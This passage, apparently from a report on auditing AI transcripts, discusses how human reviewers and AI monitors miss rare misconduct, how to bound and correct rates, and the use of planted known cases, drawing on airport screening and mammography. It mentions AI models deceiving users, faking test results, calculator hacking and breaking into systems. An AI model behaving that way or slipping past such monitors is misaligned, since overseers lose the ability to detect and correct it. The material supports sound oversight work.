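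Careful readers of the same conversations can report quite different defect rates. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand. Two people independently read 80 test conversations with the agent, using the same written definitions of a defect. One flagged 15 conversations (19%) and the other flagged 9 (11%), with 8 in common. In seven of the eight conversations they disagreed on, one reader had missed a real defect.

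Chance also affects the number of cases in a sample. When the true rate is 0.1%, a random sample of 20,000 conversations could easily contain 12 to 29 cases. That range is wider than the gap between the number of cases found by a reader with a 93% hit rate and by one with a 70% hit rate. A larger sample reduces this uncertainty but not the effect of misses. In 2 million conversations, chance would move the number of cases by only about 4% either way, but a reader with a 70% hit rate would still miss 30% of them.

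### A clean result

Suppose a reader checks 1,000 random conversations and finds no deception. The true rate could still be above zero, because a random sample can miss rare cases. If the true rate is p, the chance that n random conversations contain no case is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. Setting this to 5% gives np = ln 20, or about 3, so the usual 95% upper bound is about 3/n, which is 0.3% here. At any higher rate, a sample of this size would contain at least one case more than 95% of the time.

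In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommend this rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. They credit it to Hanley and limit it to samples of more than 30.

The rule assumes that the reader would have recognised any case in the sample. If the reader catches only 70% of cases, a conversation produces a finding only if it contains a case and the reader catches it, which has a probability of 0.7p. The chance of finding nothing is then (1 − 0.7p)ⁿ, and setting this to 5% gives:

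upper bound = 3 / (0.7 × n)

If a reader with a 70% hit rate finds no misbehavior in 1,000 conversations, the upper bound on the misbehavior rate is about 0.43%, the same as for 700 conversations read perfectly. To support a claim of 0.3%, the reader would need to find none in about 1,430 conversations. At a hit rate of 50%, the bound for 1,000 conversations is 0.6%, and at 10% it is 3%.

The auditor also has to allow for uncertainty in the hit rate. If the 70% comes from a test in which the reader caught 14 of 20 known cases, the true hit rate could plausibly be as low as 48%. The cautious bound would then be about 0.62%.

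A clean result shows nothing if the hit rate might be zero. Zhang and colleagues studied an ordering agent whose automatic quality check passed all 100 conversations in one batch. By the usual rule, at most 3% should have had a defect, but human review of the same batch confirmed 23 defects. The check failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no answer or broke one of a few fixed rules, so it could not detect most of the problems people found. An AI judge had noted many such problems. In a later set of 220 conversations, it reported a suspected bug in 125, but the developers had not connected its notes to the check, which passed all 220.

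Zhang and colleagues point out that the Rogan–Gladen estimator cannot correct a reported rate of zero, because the estimate is then zero or negative whatever the hit rate. An upper bound on the true rate is still possible, but only with separate evidence that the hit rate is above zero. In medicine, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* likewise advises that when a trial reports no side effects, researchers should ask how thoroughly its staff looked for them.

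### A trend

Companies also use audits to check whether a new model behaves better than the last one. Suppose the true rate of deception falls tenfold, from 1% to 0.1%. The table shows how many of 10,000 conversations a reader would flag for each model, under different assumptions.

| Reader | Flagged before | Flagged after | Apparent improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches every case, no false alarms | 100 | 10 | 10-fold |
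| Hit rate stays at 80% | 80 | 8 | 10-fold |
| Hit rate falls from 80% to 60% | 80 | 6 | 13-fold |
| Hit rate stays at 80%, false alarm rate stays at 0.1% | 90 | 18 | 5-fold |
| Hit rate stays at 80%, false alarm rate rises from 0 to 0.1% | 80 | 18 | 4.4-fold |

A constant hit rate, however low, does not distort the ratio between two months' figures. If the hit rate falls as deception becomes rarer, as the low-prevalence effect predicts, the improvement looks larger than it is. In the last row, prevalence-induced concept change hides more than half of the improvement.

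In the fourth row, the reader's standards never change, but the audit still understates the improvement by half, because the ten or so false alarms stay while the real cases disappear. An auditor can avoid this by having someone recheck the flagged conversations. To guard against a change in the reader's standards, the auditor could shuffle old and new conversations together and hide their dates, so that the reader encounters the same prevalence while judging both.

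A trend can also come from a change in the sample. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations in which Claude might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. Among conversations on which users had sent feedback, the share with moderate or severe potential for such distortion appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. They say a change in who sends feedback could be one reason.

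### A borrowed hit rate

The Rogan–Gladen estimator corrects a reported rate only if the auditor knows H and F. The easy way to measure them is to give the reader a test set with known answers, half of them targets. But because of the low-prevalence effect, a hit rate measured this way can be too high for real traffic. A reader who catches 93% of targets in the test set and 70% in real traffic will find 14 of the 20 cases in 20,000 conversations. Dividing the reported 0.07% by 93% gives 0.075%, or about 15 cases, which recovers only one of the six that the reader missed. The radiologists in the mammography study showed a similar gap between the test session and the clinic.

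This breaks a condition that Edwards and colleagues call "transportability", meaning that the hit rate and false alarm rate from the test must hold in the main study. They also give an example in which the condition holds but the correction is still fragile. In a survey in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. A separate validation study had found that the test detected 94% of infections and wrongly flagged 1 of 32 uninfected people. These figures give a corrected prevalence of 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. If the test had wrongly flagged two of the 32, the corrected prevalence would have been about −1%.

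The same problem is worse when misconduct is rare. By the 3/n rule, a reader who flags none of 3,000 harmless test conversations could still have a false alarm rate of 0.1%, enough to double the count in the earlier example.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes the same correction for evaluations that an AI model scores, with a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty in both rates. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) adds that a larger test set would narrow the interval, but the correction would still assume that the test set resembles the data.

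Precision, the share of flags that are correct, carries over even less well than the hit rate because it depends directly on prevalence. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) describes one detector whose precision averaged 95.5% on two datasets in which 100% and 82% of items were targets, but was 18% on a third in which about 10% were. No flag could have been wrong in the all-target dataset, so the detector's perfect precision there can't be used to estimate how often it raises false alarms.

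OpenAI's *GPT-5*, a report on that model's safety tests, describes an AI monitor that read models' written reasoning in conversations representative of real use. The monitor flagged deception in about 4.8% of responses from o3, an older model, and about 2.1% from GPT-5's reasoning version. On a separate internal dataset, OpenAI estimated the monitor's precision at 81% and its hit rate at 84%.

If both figures held for both models, the true rates would be about 4.6% and 2.0%, a 2.3-fold improvement. But precision should fall when deception becomes rarer. If precision was 81% for o3, the monitor wrongly flagged about 1% of o3's honest responses. If it wrongly flagged the same share of the newer model's honest responses, its precision there would be only about 55%, the newer model's true rate would be 1.4%, and the improvement would be 3.4-fold.

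It is hard to attribute the whole fall to missed cases, because the monitor's hit rate would have had to drop by more than half between the two models. The size of the improvement is uncertain. For example, a constant false alarm rate would make the true improvement larger than 2.3-fold.

### Finding cases and estimating a rate

Some audits try to estimate how common misconduct is, and others try to find cases so that developers can fix the cause. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* (Stevenson, 2021) gives separate formulas for estimating the prevalence of a disease and for detecting whether it is present. If 0.1% of conversations contain misconduct, a perfect reader needs about 3,000 random conversations to be 95% sure of finding at least one case, and a reader with a 70% hit rate needs about 4,300. Even a perfect reader needs about 96,000 to estimate the rate to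 within a fifth of its true value with the same confidence.

Misses also affect the two kinds of audit differently. If the auditor knows that the reader catches 70% of cases, dividing the reported rate by 0.7 corrects the estimate, but it does not reveal which six conversations the reader missed. When Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for break-ins, it needed to know which systems Claude had entered, and an accurate estimate of the number of incidents would not have identified them. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* calls the search forensic.

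In a search for cases, misses matter less the more often a fault recurs. A reader with a 70% hit rate has a 30% chance of missing a fault that appears once and a 9% chance of missing one that appears twice. If a fault appears 20 times, the reader will almost certainly notice it at least once, which may be enough for developers to fix it.

That calculation assumes that misses are independent, but sometimes they aren't. In one batch, the automatic check on the ordering agent caught only two of the nine recurring problems that people found. It did worst on problems that show up only when a reader compares several turns, such as an item in the cart that the customer never ordered. If human readers skim and tend to miss similar problems, they could miss all 20 appearances of a fault.

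Researchers also measure a search by how soon it leads to a first case. *Hodoscope* (2026), which presents a method for sorting AI agents' logs so that suspicious actions come up early, counts how many actions a reviewer must inspect before reaching one that is clearly misconduct. The count comes from that action's place in the order, so it assumes the reviewer recognises it. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a reader who takes conversations at random reaches the first case after 1,000 on average, but a reader with a 70% hit rate flags a first case only after about 1,430.

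Auditors can concentrate their search on the conversations most likely to contain cases. The share of cases in that sample is much higher than in ordinary use, so auditors cannot report it as the rate in ordinary use unless they weight the sample.

Meletis and colleagues describe a way to decide how thorough a search should be. They multiply the chance of a false clean result by the damage that would follow, add the cost of surveillance, and choose the programme with the lowest total. By this reasoning, an audit for break-ins should involve far more reading than one for flattery, even if both are equally rare.

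### Small errors and tiny rates

When misconduct is this rare, missed cases don't change the answer to some questions. Whether 0.07% or 0.1% of conversations contain deception, the chatbot is honest in more than 99.8% of them. If a company only wants to know whether deception affects more than 1% of conversations, all four readers in the first table would give it the right answer.

But a low rate can still mean many cases when an AI is widely used. Sharma and colleagues make this point about their own finding that the most common severe form of the problem they studied occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. They cite a 2025 figure of 800 million weekly ChatGPT users. If each user had one conversation a week, the difference between 0.07% and 0.1% would be 240,000 deceptive conversations every week.

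The objection is also wrong to compare the error with 100%, because a false alarm rate of 0.1% is as large as the rate the audit is trying to measure. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking* estimates that 99.9534% of that model's outputs will not violate the company's harassment policy, so about one in 2,100 will. If the grader behind such an estimate wrongly flagged one harmless output in 10,000, those mistakes would make up about a fifth of the reported violations. If it missed 30% of real violations and made no false alarms, the true rate would be 0.067% instead of 0.047%. The last two decimals would be meaningful only if OpenAI knew the grader's false alarm rate to within a few outputs per 100,000.

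## Planting known cases among the real ones

An auditor can measure a reviewer's hit rate during the real work, rather than relying on one from a separate test, by hiding known cases of misconduct among the conversations and counting how many the reviewer flags. Each planted case is called a seeded positive, or seed.

Planted cases let an auditor measure the hit rate, because the auditor knows how many there are. They may also raise it, because reviewers then see targets more often. These two uses can conflict. If planted cases make a reviewer catch more, the measured hit rate will probably be higher than the same reviewer's hit rate on real cases in a month without them. An auditor who only wants to measure should therefore plant few cases and keep the results from the reviewer, as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms. Reducing misses calls for more planted cases, and usually for telling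 reviewers how they did.

### Threat image projection

Many airports plant known cases among real bags every day. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) describe the system, called threat image projection, in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* Software merges a pre-recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb with the image of a passenger's bag. It has to choose a position and angle, match the colour and brightness to whatever overlaps the weapon, and apply the same processing, such as edge sharpening, to the weapon and the bag. Screeners search the image as usual, and if they report the weapon, the system immediately tells them that it was a projection.

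Regulators in many countries require these systems. At many airports that follow EU rules, screeners whose hit rate on projected threats falls below a minimum must take extra training and pass a test on X-ray images before they return to screening. American screeners also go back to training if their monthly score is too low, according to Becker and colleagues. In Britain, the national aviation security programme regulates projection for cabin baggage. QinetiQ creates the weapon items and reviews the finished images for quality, according to its *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*. The Department for Transport's *Threat image projection library software* lists the images approved for British equipment.

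Airports mainly use projection to train screeners and check their performance. The evidence that it also helps them catch real weapons is weak. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rose at airports that adopted the system compared with those that did not, and screeners said it made the work more engaging. But airports that adopt projection may differ from the others in equipment or training, and the American performance data are classified.

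### Bursts of frequent targets

Wolfe's laboratory tested planting known cases in the last of seven experiments with baggage images, published in 2007. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes the design. Participants first practised on 300 images, half of which contained a target. They then searched 1,000 images at 2% prevalence without feedback. Among these images, the researchers inserted ten bursts of 40 images, half with a target, and gave feedback during the bursts. The bursts raised the prevalence participants experienced from 2% to about 16%.

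Participants then missed no more targets at 2% prevalence than at 50%. However, their false alarms rose and their d′ stayed about the same, so the bursts had made them readier to flag without making them better at recognising weapons. Peltier and Becker report that only this one of the laboratory's seven manipulations raised detection of rare targets.

Two later studies used bursts with professionals. One tested cytologists, who check cell samples for signs of cervical cancer, and the other tested the newly trained airport officers. Chen and Howe report that in both studies the more liberal criterion lasted into the rare-target images that followed, and d′ also rose. Practice could explain part of the officers' gain. A burst's effect wears off over a few dozen images, so an auditor would have to repeat the bursts often.

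### Scattered seeds

Becker and colleagues compared a burst with seeds scattered through the work, in the same 2026 paper as the eye-tracking experiment described earlier. They asked 102 students to look for a T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T, without feedback. Each student did this once with only those displays and once with 50 extra ones. For about half of the students, the extra displays came in a single burst in the middle, and half of those displays contained a T. For the rest, all 50 contained a T and appeared at random points. After each extra display, the program told students whether it had contained a T and circled the T if so.

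Both arrangements raised the hit rate on the real displays by similar amounts. Scattered seeds have the practical advantage that the searcher never spends long away from real work, and they let a supervisor track the hit rate over time and notice when someone needs a break.

In the second experiment, 160 students looked for either a T or an O. Each letter appeared in 15 of 150 real displays, and the researchers mixed 50 seeds in with these displays in different proportions. The middle column of the table is calculated from these numbers. The last column gives the average change in the hit rate divided by how much that change varied between students.

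| Share of seeds showing a given letter | Displays that contained that letter, counting seeds | Change in its hit rate on real displays |
|---|---|---|
| No seeds at all | 10% | (comparison) |
| 0% | 7.5% | −0.16 (not reliable) |
| 20% | 12.5% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 20% | 0.70 |
| 80% | 27.5% | 0.60 |
| 100% | 32.5% | 0.82 |

Seeding one letter did not raise the hit rate for the other, and may have lowered it slightly, although the drop was small enough to be chance. The seeds also made the other letter rarer among the displays that students saw, because they added 50 displays without it.

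In the third experiment, which used eye tracking, seeds raised the hit rate from 68.0% to 75.6%. Students missed about a quarter fewer real targets, and their false alarms did not reliably rise. Becker and colleagues suggest that the seeds made students better at finding targets rather than more willing to flag. But false alarms were so rare in these experiments that they could not calculate d′ or c.

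With so few false alarms, a change in the criterion would be hard to see. If students wrongly flagged 0.5% of displays without seeds and their d′ stayed the same, a more liberal criterion that raised hits from 68.0% to 75.6% would raise false alarms to about 0.9%. Each student would make about half an extra false alarm in 120 displays without a target.

Even such a small rise would matter in an audit. If 0.1% of conversations contain deception, mistakenly flagging an extra 0.4% of the harmless ones would add about four false alarms for every real case.

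### Does the benefit come from feedback?

Seeds change how often targets seem to appear, and they usually come with feedback. Becker and colleagues separated the two in their fourth experiment. All 81 students searched displays with and without seeds, but only 43 received feedback on the seeds. To the other 38, a seed looked like any other display.

Planting known cases raised the average hit rate from 68.7% to 74.4%. The rise did not reliably depend on feedback, which suggests that most of the benefit came from targets seeming more common. This agrees with the earlier finding that people's beliefs about how common targets are affect how readily they flag them.

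Feedback may still help with the rarer seeds. Without it, seeding helped students find only the letter that appeared in 80% of the seeds. With it, seeding also seemed to help them find the other letter, though the evidence was weak. Becker and colleagues point out that students who received no feedback missed about 30% of the seeds, and an unnoticed seed cannot make targets seem more common. They therefore recommend feedback, especially after a missed seed.

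Students who received feedback also had a higher hit rate overall, 75.1% compared with 68.0%. But those averages include the displays searched without seeds, when neither group received feedback. Some of the gap may therefore come from a difference between the two groups, or from a habit carried over from the displays with seeds.

### Seeds or a second reader

Reading planted cases takes time that a screening service could spend reading each real item twice. In Victoria, Australia, two radiologists read each mammogram, and a third settles disagreements. Chen and Howe tested whether it would be better for one person to read each image and use the time saved to read planted cases. Their participants were mostly students, and the images were simulations rather than real mammograms.

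In the first experiment, participants looked for a faint T in a noisy picture, and in the second for a fuzzy disc that represented a malignant tumour. Targets appeared in 4% of the real images, and another 4% contained a harmless lookalike. Seeds raised the share of images participants saw with a target to 44%, which requires about 70 seeds for every 100 real images. The researchers told participants that they had added fake targets to make targets more common.

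In both experiments, the odds were about 9 to 1 that the hit rate was higher with seeds than with double reading. In the second experiment, false alarms almost tripled to about 20%, with no sign of a higher d′. In the first, there was weak evidence of a higher d′, but participants also took longer to clear an image, 23 seconds with seeds compared with 14 with double reading. Chen and Howe concluded that they could not recommend a clinical trial.

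This does not show that seeds are useless, because the study had no group in which one person read each image without seeds. With seeds, a flag stood if either of two reviewers agreed with it, while with double reading, a flag raised by only one of the pair needed the agreement of a single reviewer. That difference could have raised both hits and false alarms with seeds. With only seven pairs of first readers, the study also could not measure a small gain in d′ precisely.

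### Known answers in a labelling contest

Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, tested how common targets should be among items with known answers. They recruited 290 people through DiagnosUs, an app where users compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. Participants judged whether white blood cells were blasts. A third of the images had known answers, and participants received feedback only on those. The app also ranked participants by how well they did on those images.

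Two-thirds of the images stood for the real stream, and 20% of these showed blasts. The other third had known answers, and the share showing blasts was 20% for some participants and 50% for others. The higher rate raised the overall share of blasts that participants saw only from 20% to 30%, but misses in the real stream fell and false alarms rose. When 20% of the known images showed blasts, participants missed 35% to 40% of the blasts in the real stream and wrongly flagged 10% to 15% of normal cells. When 50% did, the two error rates were much closer to each other.

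The contest rules may explain part of this. A contestant who wants to rank high should use the criterion that works best on the images with known answers. When half of those images are blasts, that criterion is more liberal than the one that would work best on the real stream. The experiment cannot separate the effects of prizes, feedback and experienced prevalence.

Suppose a reviewer misses 37.5% of blasts and wrongly flags 12.5% of normal cells. Moving the criterion to c = 0 with the same d′ would make both error rates about 23%. In 1,000 images with 200 blasts, the reviewer would miss about 29 fewer blasts and wrongly flag about 85 more normal cells. If blasts were rarer, the reviewer would wrongly flag more normal cells for each extra blast caught.

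Epping and colleagues also used the known answers to correct people's judgments afterwards. Some participants had answered with a probability instead of yes or no. The researchers fitted this formula to the images with known answers and applied it to the rest:

ln(f / (1 − f)) = α × ln(p / (1 − p)) + β

Here p is the stated probability, f is the corrected one, and α and β are chosen so that f best matches the known answers. A positive β raises every probability.

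When 20% of the known images were blasts, correcting each person's answers separately made the results worse, and individuals missed about 60% of real blasts. The researchers then averaged nine people's corrected answers for each image and applied the formula again to the averages. This cut misses to around 9%, with false alarms at about 3%.

Few audits could afford nine human readers per conversation. The method might suit AI graders better, since running one several times costs less than hiring several people. Epping and colleagues also trained image classifiers on the participants' labels, and classifiers trained on labels from the 20% groups missed more blasts than those trained on labels from the 50% groups. An audit that trains its AI grader on human labels could likewise pass on the reviewers' misses.

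### Fifty seeds in a thousand conversations

Suppose an auditor draws 1,000 random conversations, one of which (0.1%) contains a deceptive reply, and adds 50 known cases of deception. The reviewer now sees 51 targets in 1,050 conversations, which raises the prevalence from 0.1% to about 5%. If the reviewer flags 35 of the 50 known cases, the measured hit rate is 70%, with a 95% interval from about 56% to 81%. The auditor has to remove the known cases from both the flags and the total before calculating the rate of deception. Otherwise the calculated rate would be more than 3%.

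The table shows how the result changes with the number of seeds, for a reviewer who catches 70% of seeds and takes four minutes per conversation. The last column is the rise in hit rate that planting must produce to find as many real cases as spending the same time on more random conversations.

| Seeds per 1,000 conversations | Experienced prevalence | 95% interval for the hit rate | Extra reading time | Rise in hit rate needed |
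|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1% | 40% to 89% | 40 minutes | 0.7 points |
| 50 | 4.9% | 56% to 81% | 3 hours 20 minutes | 3.5 points |
| 200 | 16.8% | 63% to 76% | 13 hours 20 minutes | 14 points |

The last column comes from comparing two ways to spend the same hours, reading s more random conversations or planting s seeds. Here n is the number of random conversations, p the prevalence, H the hit rate without seeds, and g the rise in the hit rate with them. The extra reading finds about s × p × H real cases, and the seeds lead to n × p × g extra cases being found. The two are equal when g = H × s/n. Prevalence cancels out, so the comparison is the same however rare the misconduct is.

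Becker and colleagues used 50 seeds for 150 real displays. The hit rate rose by 7.6 points, but it would have had to rise by about 23 for seeding to beat searching more real displays. Nobody appears to have tested whether far fewer seeds, such as 50 per 1,000 conversations, would raise the hit rate of people who read transcripts.

Airports can't make this exchange, because they have to screen every bag, and searching more bags would not make up for a missed bomb. Auditors who search a fixed set of agent logs for break-ins are in a similar position. But auditors who sample from millions of chats can read more of them, so their main reason to plant seeds is to measure the hit rate.

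Fifty seeds are enough for a useful measurement. If the reviewer finds no real case in the 1,000 conversations, the low end of the hit-rate interval gives a cautious upper bound of about 0.53% on the true rate. The auditor can also pool results across batches. Twenty batches with 50 seeds each would narrow the interval to about three points either side of 70%, and the reviewer would still experience a prevalence of 5%. Pooling assumes that the reviewer's hit rate stays the same from batch to batch.

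The measurement is less reliable for judging individual reviewers. Suppose a company copied the airports and retrained anyone who caught fewer than 35 of 50 seeds in a month. A reviewer whose true hit rate is 80% would fall below that line by chance in about 3% of months and have a 31% chance of doing so at least once in a year.

Seeds can also measure an AI grader's hit rate. But if the grader reads each conversation in a separate session, seeds can't raise its hit rate through experienced prevalence, because it has no record of the earlier conversations.

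### Seeds that look planted

If reviewers can recognise seeds, they can score well without being good at finding real misconduct. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 airport screeners rate 600 projected images, with at least 12 ratings for each. The ratings suggest that 24% of the images had a weapon in an impossible position or at an odd angle, such as one that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and that 26% had an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Overall, 34% had at least one of these faults. The share was 65% when the weapon was among loose items in a tray and 8% when it was in a bag.

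The screeners had just spent an hour learning about such faults, so they may have noticed more than they would at work. Before rating particular faults, they rated only 14% of images as looking artificial in general.

Screeners at that airport caught 88% of projected threats on average. If they caught every image with a fault, they caught only about 82% of the others. The same problem could be larger in an audit. Suppose a reviewer flags 35 of 50 seeds, or 70%, including all 17 that look planted. The reviewer caught only 18 of the 33 realistic seeds, or 55%. If the reviewer also finds 14 real cases, an auditor who divides 14 by the overall 70% would estimate 20 real cases in total. Using the catch rate for realistic seeds instead gives about 26.

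Editing a harmless conversation to add a lie can leave similar faults in the text. The added reply may differ in style from the others, or a false claim about running tests may appear in a chat where nobody wrote code. In an agent log, the final message may refer to a file the agent never opened. A blatant lie in an ordinary chat may also be too easy to spot, like the gun on the purse.

An auditor can check for this by asking reviewers who don't know the answers to sort seeds from confirmed real cases. If they do better than chance, the seeds are noticeably different from the real cases. The auditor can also edit some harmless conversations in the same way without adding misconduct, so that signs of editing no longer identify the seeds. This adds reading time, but it also measures how often reviewers wrongly flag harmless conversations.

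Real cases from earlier audits look more natural. But auditors have them only because somebody caught them, so they may be easier to catch than the cases reviewers miss. Evans and colleagues reduced this problem by including mammograms that radiologists had once read as clear. Auditors could similarly use misconduct that a reviewer cleared but that came to light later, for example through a user's complaint.

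Reviewers may also remember a planted case. At the airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, the system projected each weapon image about 375 times in a year on average, though onto different bags. A reviewer is likely to recognise a distinctive conversation the second time it appears, so an auditor needs a steady supply of new ones.

### Misconduct nobody thought to plant

Seeds measure how well reviewers catch the kinds of misconduct the auditor planted. OpenAI learned about calculator hacking only after releasing a model that did it, so an auditor who planted seeds before then would probably not have included any examples of it. If reviewers had caught 70% of the planted forged citations and false claims about tests, the auditor would still have learned little about whether they could spot calculator hacking.

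Planting one kind of target may even draw attention away from other kinds, as the table of Ts and Os suggests. According to Chen and Howe, a water bottle that appeared in 44% of images in the 2007 baggage experiments did not help people find a gun that appeared in 1%. But when the target was any tool, people found a rare tool more often if another tool was common. The bursts also worked when the planted guns and knives differed from the real ones.

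Becker and colleagues therefore think that varied seeds from one broad category, such as guns, knives and bombs, might help people find weapons in general. They have not tested this, and say that planting seeds to match every kind of threat often enough could be impractical. An auditor of AI conversations would face the same difficulty, because a forged citation and an omitted cancellation fee read very differently.

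One partial remedy is to plant mostly known kinds of misconduct, with feedback, and a few cases of a kind reviewers have not practised on, without feedback. The hit rate on the unpractised kind would show how well reviewers find misconduct they are not expecting. Five such cases in one batch would be too few to estimate that rate well, but ten batches would provide 50. The estimate would still cover only kinds of misconduct that someone had thought to plant.

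### What to tell reviewers

Chen and Howe told participants about the fake targets because radiologists would have to know about them in a clinic. Participants still became more willing to flag, so seeds seem to work without deception. Airport screeners also know about projection. Reviewers whose scores can affect their jobs have a strong claim to know that the company is testing them.

Auditors should not tell reviewers exactly how many seeds a batch contains. A reviewer who knows there are 50 and has found 50 has less reason to read the rest carefully. Auditors can vary the number from batch to batch and tell reviewers the range.

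Reviewers also need to learn quickly which of their flags were planted cases. If most targets are planted, reviewers may assume that a real one is another test and treat it casually. In the airport system, a screener who flags a projected weapon immediately sees a message saying it was a projection. If no message appears, the screener has to treat the weapon as real. Audit software could work the same way, with reviewers sending every flag that didn't trigger a message to a second reader.

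For vague kinds of misconduct such as flattery, reviewers need feedback on harmless items as well as on seeds. Telling reviewers afterwards that "a strong start" was harmless would show them where the company draws the line, which they can't learn if every item with a known answer is a target. Blatant seeds might also help keep a reviewer's standard from shifting, as a constant supply of blue dots did for Levari's students, though nobody appears to have tested this with transcripts.

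## Short shifts, second readers and incentives

Besides planting known cases, which changes what reviewers see, auditors can limit how long reviewers work at a stretch, ask more than one person to read each conversation, or give reviewers stronger incentives to find misbehavior. Short shifts are meant to prevent tiredness, which is a different problem from the rarity of targets.

### Tiredness and rarity

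In the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long radar operators could search for submarines before they began to overlook them. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied this with a clock test, which he described in 1948. Volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer move round a blank dial, one step each second. About once in 150 steps, the pointer jumped twice the usual distance, and the volunteer had to respond. Volunteers noticed fewer double jumps after the first half-hour, a decline called the vigilance decrement.

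The low-prevalence effect does not need time to build up in this way. When Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner mixed common and rare tools in one session, participants missed the rarest kind far more often than the most common. Tiredness can't explain the gap, because both kinds appeared in the same stretch of work.

The two problems are also only loosely related in individuals. Peltier and Becker gave their 141 students a 15-minute vigilance test, in which letters appeared one at a time and the students pressed a key whenever an X followed an A. Students whose performance declined less from the first quarter of the test to the last were better at finding a rare T among Ls, but the correlation was 0.29, so the vigilance score accounts for about 8% of the variation in their success at finding rare targets.

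Rare targets and long shifts can impair a reviewer at the same time. Carnegie Mellon University's *"Inattentional Blindness," Not Incompetence, Could Explain Many Failures To Detect Threats* describes experiments in which people watched simulated security cameras for two hours. They missed about 45% of threats when only two occurred, and 25% when threats were more frequent. Everyone watched for the same length of time, so rarity seems to have added to any effect of the long watch.

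Tiredness may also reduce the share of targets caught by more when targets are rare. Suppose that tiredness raises a reviewer's criterion by 0.3 and leaves d′ at 2. A reviewer who started at c = 0 goes from catching 84% of targets to catching 76%. A reviewer who had already moved to c = 1 because targets were rare goes from 50% to 38%.

### How long screeners stay accurate

European airport screeners may view X-ray images of cabin baggage for only 20 minutes at a stretch (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023, *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*). They must then take a ten-minute break or switch to another task. A similar rule for cargo applies only when images arrive without interruption. The 20-minute limit for cabin baggage still appears to be in force. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/920* changed the rules on cargo and staff certification but not this limit,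 and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/449* deals with topics such as access control, cargo and airport supplies. American officers have worked in 30-minute turns.

Regulators probably took the 20-minute figure from vigilance research like Mackworth's, according to an airport security expert cited by Buser and colleagues. The figure does not come from research on X-ray images. Screening bags differs from the clock test because the screener must search a complicated picture.

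Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) tested the limit in a simulation. Professional screeners inspected cabin baggage for 60 minutes, either straight through or with a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes. Performance did not fall in either group, although screeners who worked without breaks reported more distress. Screeners got faster as the hour went on, and their false alarms fell after the first 20 minutes. But the simulation had no waiting passengers, and 12.5% of the bags contained a target, far more than at an airport.

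Meuter and Lacherez (2016) used records of projected threats from a working airport, where sessions lasted up to 30 minutes. Buser and colleagues report that hit rates in the study stayed level when images arrived slowly. When screeners handled more than 5.4 images a minute, the hit rate fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30. The miss rate more than doubled, and most of the rise came after 20 minutes, when a European screener would have stopped.

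In the 2023 study, Buser and colleagues ran a four-month trial at an international airport, letting 22 screeners work for up to 60 minutes at a time while 19 others kept to about 20. The two groups caught almost the same share of projected threats, 85.5% and 85.7%. Among the screeners with longer sessions, the hit rate fell over time only when the workload was high. In that case, the published model implies a drop from about 87% at one standard deviation before the average time in a session to about 81% at one standard deviation after it.

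Buser and colleagues suggest allowing shifts of 30 or 40 minutes. Their evidence supports a flexible 40-minute shift better than a fixed one, because screeners could stop whenever they felt tired and their sessions averaged 35 minutes. Screeners who answered a survey said the work became difficult after about 39 minutes on average.

A much larger study did find a small fall in hit rate within ordinary sessions of about 20 minutes. *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments* (Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2024) analysed 642,035 decisions on projected threats by 1,482 screeners. Its model implies a loss of about 0.6 percentage points between a fairly early and a fairly late point in a session, or 0.8 points at a high workload. In the same model, a fairly weak screener detects about 80% of threats and a fairly strong one about 92%, so choosing and training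 screeners matters far more than time spent within a 20-minute session. Working in a quiet room away from passengers raised the hit rate by 1.1 points, which is also more than the loss over time.

The field studies therefore show that performance falls more with time on task when people work fast, but their results differ on whether it falls at all at a normal pace. Sample size alone could explain the difference, since only Latscha and colleagues had enough data to detect a fall of half a point.

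Evidence from breast screening contradicts them more directly. In England, two people read each mammogram. If both work through a batch in the same order, both read the last mammograms when they are most tired. Taylor-Phillips and others (2016) ran a trial with more than a million women in which the second reader took some batches in reverse order, so that at least one reader would be fresh for every image. Readers found cancer in just under 0.9% of women either way. Batches held about 30 women, or 15 to 45 minutes of reading at 30 to 90 seconds each, so the trial does not rule out an effect of tiredness in longer sessions.

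A later analysis of time on task in the same trial found no vigilance decrement. As a batch went on, readers became faster and raised fewer false alarms, with no reliable change in their hit rate. Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025) suggest in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* that looking for signs of cancer is motivating in itself. Unlike airport screeners, mammogram readers also don't have a queue of passengers waiting.

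### Why people speed up

Buser and colleagues argue that their results don't fit two traditional explanations of the vigilance decrement, that attention runs out with use and that monotony makes the mind wander. Screeners did worst when many bags arrived, but if boredom were the cause, they should have done worst when few did. They also worked faster, which is hard to explain if their attention was running out.

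They prefer a theory that Rubinstein proposed in 2020, in which people unconsciously save effort by searching faster, and therefore flag less. The screeners in the field trial searched faster and flagged less as a session went on. Latscha and colleagues found that responses that missed a threat became faster with time, while the time taken to find a threat hardly changed.

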